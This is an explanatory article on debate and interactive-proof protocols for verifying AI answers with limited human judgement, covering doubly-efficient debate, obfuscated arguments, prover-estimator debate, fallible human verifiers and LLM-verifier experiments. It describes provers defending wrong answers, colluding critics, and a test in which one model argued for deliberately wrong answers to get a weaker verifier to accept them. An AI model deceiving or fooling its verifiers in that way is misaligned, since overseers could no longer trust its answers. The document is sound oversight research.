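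Any soundness theorem is then relative to the oracle. It can guarantee that the verifier accepts only contracts that would pass the lawyer's full review. If the lawyer would overlook a bad clause, a contract with that clause counts as correct under the theorem. A verifier could always run the full review itself, so the theorems are useful only because the verifiers they cover need far fewer judgements.

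### What a single prover can show

Classical interactive proofs need a precise definition of every step of a computation, and a step that consults a human judge has none. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof that no efficient interactive proof exists for all computations that consult an oracle. For example, one bad clause among 1,000 makes the contract incorrect, and if the other clauses give no hint of where it is, the verifier has to ask about most of them to be reasonably sure of finding it.

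A single prover can be enough when the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judge's answers would not change it. Suppose a model reports that most of 1,000 comments on a proposal are favourable, and that reversing this result would require changing at least 5% of the judgements. To lie about the result, a prover would have to misreport at least 50 judgements. A verifier that repeats 90 judgements chosen at random finds a false one with 99% probability, and 90 would also be enough for a million comments. The full protocol is more complicated, because a question to the judge may depend on earlier answers, and the prover has to show that it asked the right questions.

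### Two provers and a disputed step

For tasks where a single error matters, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses two competing provers, an advocate that claims the answer is correct and a critic that disputes it.

Suppose the contract has eight clauses and the lawyer would object only to clause 6. The review keeps a running count of bad clauses, and the advocate claims that the final count is 0.

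1. The advocate has to state the count after clause 4 and gives 0. This is true, so the critic disputes the second half.
2. The advocate gives 0 as the count after clause 6. The critic disputes clauses 5 and 6.
3. The advocate gives 0 as the count after clause 5. The critic disputes clause 6.

The verifier now asks the lawyer about clause 6 alone. The lawyer objects to it, so the count should have risen to 1, and the advocate loses. Admitting a count of 1 after clause 6 would not have helped, because the advocate would then have had to claim that the count later fell back to 0. If the contract is fine, an honest advocate wins whichever step the critic disputes. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a contract of 1,000 clauses takes ten rounds but only one judgement from the lawyer.

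In a second version, the advocate writes out the whole review, the critic names a faulty step, and the verifier reads only the entries that this step depends on. For a review of $T$ steps, the honest provers take about $T\log T$ time. The verifier's time grows only with $\log T$ and the length of one question, and the number of judgements stays constant.

Unlike classical soundness, the guarantee here is that there is an honest critic who defeats every advocate of a wrong answer, even one with unlimited computing power. If the critic colludes with the advocate or overlooks the bad clause, the verifier accepts the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend training to produce an honest critic, since each side gains when the other loses. After training, their proposal uses no human judgement, and the user trusts the advocate's answer unless the critic objects. *How to Avoid Debate* questions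 whether two models will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful.

The theorem also assumes that both provers can predict the lawyer's verdict on any clause, and that the whole argument is short enough for people to check in full.

Real judges disagree with each other, so the 2023 paper includes a version for noisy judgements. In its example, a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning and must exclude those with clear methodological flaws. The advocate might state that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the critic objects, the verifier asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the advocate's figure. The theorem requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K\varepsilon$. Under this condition, the verifier accepts a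 correct answer with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate reduces both kinds of error.

The number of judgements is proportional to $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. However, the protocol as written requires $192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100$ judgements, or about 20 million for $K=1$, because the verifier has to detect an error of 1/600 in the advocate's stated probability. A tighter proof might reduce the constant, but measuring a probability that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of judgements.

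### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in the contract example always knows which half contains the error. In an obfuscated argument, both sides know that an error exists but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscated arguments problem with prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two large secret primes. The advocate claims that $x$ is prime, splits the possible factors up to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. A fast test shows that $x$ is not prime, so both sides know that one of the ten claims is false. Identifying the false claim would require progress on factoring $x$, which the RSA cryptosystem assumes is infeasible. The critic can therefore only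 guess, and the advocate then splits the chosen range into ten again. After a few dozen rounds, the critic has almost certainly ended up disputing a true claim, and loses.

The 2023 protocols avoid this by requiring an argument short enough for the provers to work through in full, which rules out listing every possible divisor. But this requirement also excludes correct answers whose full justification is too long to write out, and handling such answers was a main reason for using recursive debate.

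### Estimating probabilities instead of naming the error

Prover-estimator debate replaces the critic with an estimator, which doesn't have to find the error. In each round:

1. The prover splits the current claim into $q$ subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that subclaim.

The prover earns a reward if the estimator's probability for a claim is inconsistent with its probabilities for the subclaims and the prover correctly predicts the direction of the error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the subclaims.

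Suppose each of the ten ranges is equally likely to contain the factor. The estimator can assign each range a 10% probability of containing it and still assign 100% probability that one of them does. It therefore correctly rejects the claim that $x$ is prime without locating the factor. If the prover then picks a range without a factor, the estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points, or 1 point after another split, so the prover gains very little from these errors.

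The soundness theorem states that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta.$$

Here $d$ is the number of rounds, $\eta$ is a chosen tolerance and $\rho$ measures stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

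Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim would be judged false only if at least two of the six were misjudged. If each study has a 5% chance of being misjudged, this happens with probability at most 15%, so $\rho = 3$. A nine-step proof is more fragile because an error in any step invalidates it. If each step has a 5% chance of error and no two errors occur together, the proof fails 45% of the time, so $\rho = 9$.

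An honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a $\rho$-stable argument earns an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. Soundness doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can only cause the protocol to reject a correct answer. With nine subclaims, $\rho$ can't exceed 9, so a developer could cover every argument of this size by setting $\rho = 9$, but the reward for honesty would become tiny. By the paper's rough estimate, a useful training signal takes about $\rho^d$ debates. For five rounds, that is 243 debates with $\rho = 3$ and 59,049 with $\rho = 9$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

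An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version repairs the proof by using the separate probability of each subclaim.

The guarantee is also weaker than classical soundness. It bounds the prover's average reward over a distribution of questions, and implies that at a suitable equilibrium the prover answers almost all of them correctly. Bob can't use it to determine whether his own contract is acceptable. The theorem proves only that a good estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on hard questions, and ordinary training may not find an equally good estimator. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor $q2^{3q}$, which is about 1.2 billion for nine subclaims.

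### When the person checking makes mistakes

Debate theorems define correctness by the judge's answers. Another line of work considers claims that are definitely true or false but that a human verifier may misjudge. In 2025, Baotong Zhang and João Sedoc assumed an "Effective Verifier", a person who can confirm valid replies and spot errors within a limited number of rounds before tiring. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives the resulting bound. If a false claim survives one round with probability at most $q$, it survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$. This bound assumes that rounds are independent, which is unrealistic for a human reviewer.

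The September 2026 model in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops independence and allows for two kinds of failure. The language model may give an inadequate answer to a fair question, and the person may carry out a check incorrectly. Let $a$ be a lower bound on the probability of an adequate answer to a question about a true claim, and $c$ a lower bound on the probability that the person carries out a check correctly. Both have to hold after every possible conversation so far. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, the check as the person actually performs it passes a false claim with probability at most

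$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most $\bar q$, so the score never rises on average. A nonnegative score that starts at 1 and never rises on average reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so the false acceptance probability is at most $\delta$, however the model adapts its replies. If acceptance takes $K$ passed checks, a true claim is accepted with probability at least $(ac)^K$.

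In one example, a person with a fixed amount of effort can either multiply two matrices directly or run Freivalds' test five times, with the target of accepting a wrong product at most 5% of the time. The bound on this error rate is 6.2% for direct multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, so splitting the work into easier checks helps. But the comparison depends on assumed values for how mentally demanding each task is, and halving the assumed load of direct multiplication would bring its bound within the target too.

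Another example is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser checks one random requirement each round and carries out the check correctly at least 90% of the time. A schedule with one conflict then passes a round with probability up to 99.1%, so for $\delta = 5\%$ the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Even if the model's answers are always adequate, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct schedule is $0.9^{332}$, which is below one in a trillion. The theorem guarantees nothing higher, though the organiser may do much better in practice because a badly executed check can still give the right verdict.

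### Language models in the verifier's place

Sedoc and colleagues tested a similar conversation between two language models without training either one. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest subclaim. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees don't apply here, because a language model can miss a flawed argument or reject a good one.

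The questions had known answers, which the verifier did not see. The table gives the September 2026 paper's figures for how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains harder questions from many fields.

| Prover and verifier | Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
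|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

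The method works well for the first two pairs. Of the answers that GPT-5.4-mini accepted unchanged, 97.6% were correct. The two papers report different results for the Claude pair. In the May paper, 77% of questions were accepted, and 84.2% of the accepted answers were correct. In the September paper, 55% of questions were accepted, and 93.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as correct ones. Of the answers it accepted, 15% were correct, compared with 22% of the rest, though a difference this small could be due to chance. Haiku probably lacked the knowledge to check such hard questions. The stronger pair's verifier distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones. A user who sees only the verdict can't tell whether a question is too hard for the verifier.

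The September paper also reports tests in which Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer on every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), perhaps because those were concentrated on the hardest questions. Sonnet was not trained in either test to find arguments that Haiku would accept, so a determined attacker might get more wrong answers accepted.

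### When the right answer depends on the user

Two people send a model the same request for a dinner recipe, and one is allergic to peanuts. A verifier that reads only the request and a peanut recipe has to treat both users alike, so it is wrong for one of them. Random choice doesn't help, because a verifier that accepts the recipe with probability $p$ is wrong for the allergic user with probability $p$ and for the other user with probability $1-p$.

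Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no deterministic verifier that sees only the prompt and the output can be perfectly accurate on tasks with a subjective component. Formally, a task has such a component if the reference answer still varies after the user has supplied all the information that anyone could supply.

This condition is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose one person would open an email with "Hello everyone" and another with "Dear all", but each would accept either. The reference answer depends on the person, yet a verifier that accepts both greetings is always right. The proof works only if people disagree about which outputs are acceptable, as they do about the peanut recipe.

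Even then, the argument rules out only perfect accuracy, not soundness, because a sound verifier may reject correct outputs. A verifier that rejects any recipe containing a common allergen will reject some good recipes, but it protects both users from the allergens it checks for. The approach fails only for requests where every possible answer is unacceptable to someone, since a sound verifier then has to reject them all.

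Majumdar classes a fact or preference as resolvable if the user could supply it, so the theorem doesn't cover the allergy itself. The verifier can query the user about it and include the reply in the specification. If people still disagree once they know all the facts, the specification has to name the person whose judgement counts, which makes a theorem relative to that judgement possible again.

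### Nobody has shown that the judge is reliable enough

The protocols reduce a long review to a few small judgements, but people may make those judgements badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A lawyer who sees only clause 6 may miss a conflict with clause 2. The debate theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee only that the contract passes clause-by-clause review, which may not be what Bob wants.

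The model with a fallible reviewer still lacks evidence for a value of $c$. That value must hold for every check and every earlier conversation, including conversations in which the language model gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check hard to carry out. The paper proposes a study comparing a single full review with a series of small checks, but reports no tests with people. Such a study would measure participants' average success rate against the models in the experiment, and the paper warns that an average success rate is no evidence for the bound the theorem needs.

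For the conference schedule, a builder can avoid the problem by having a program compare the times. The program can also check all 100 requirements, so the random checks are unnecessary. No program can replace the lawyer's opinion of a clause, so a builder who wants a guarantee about Bob's contract has to assume that the lawyer's answers are good enough.
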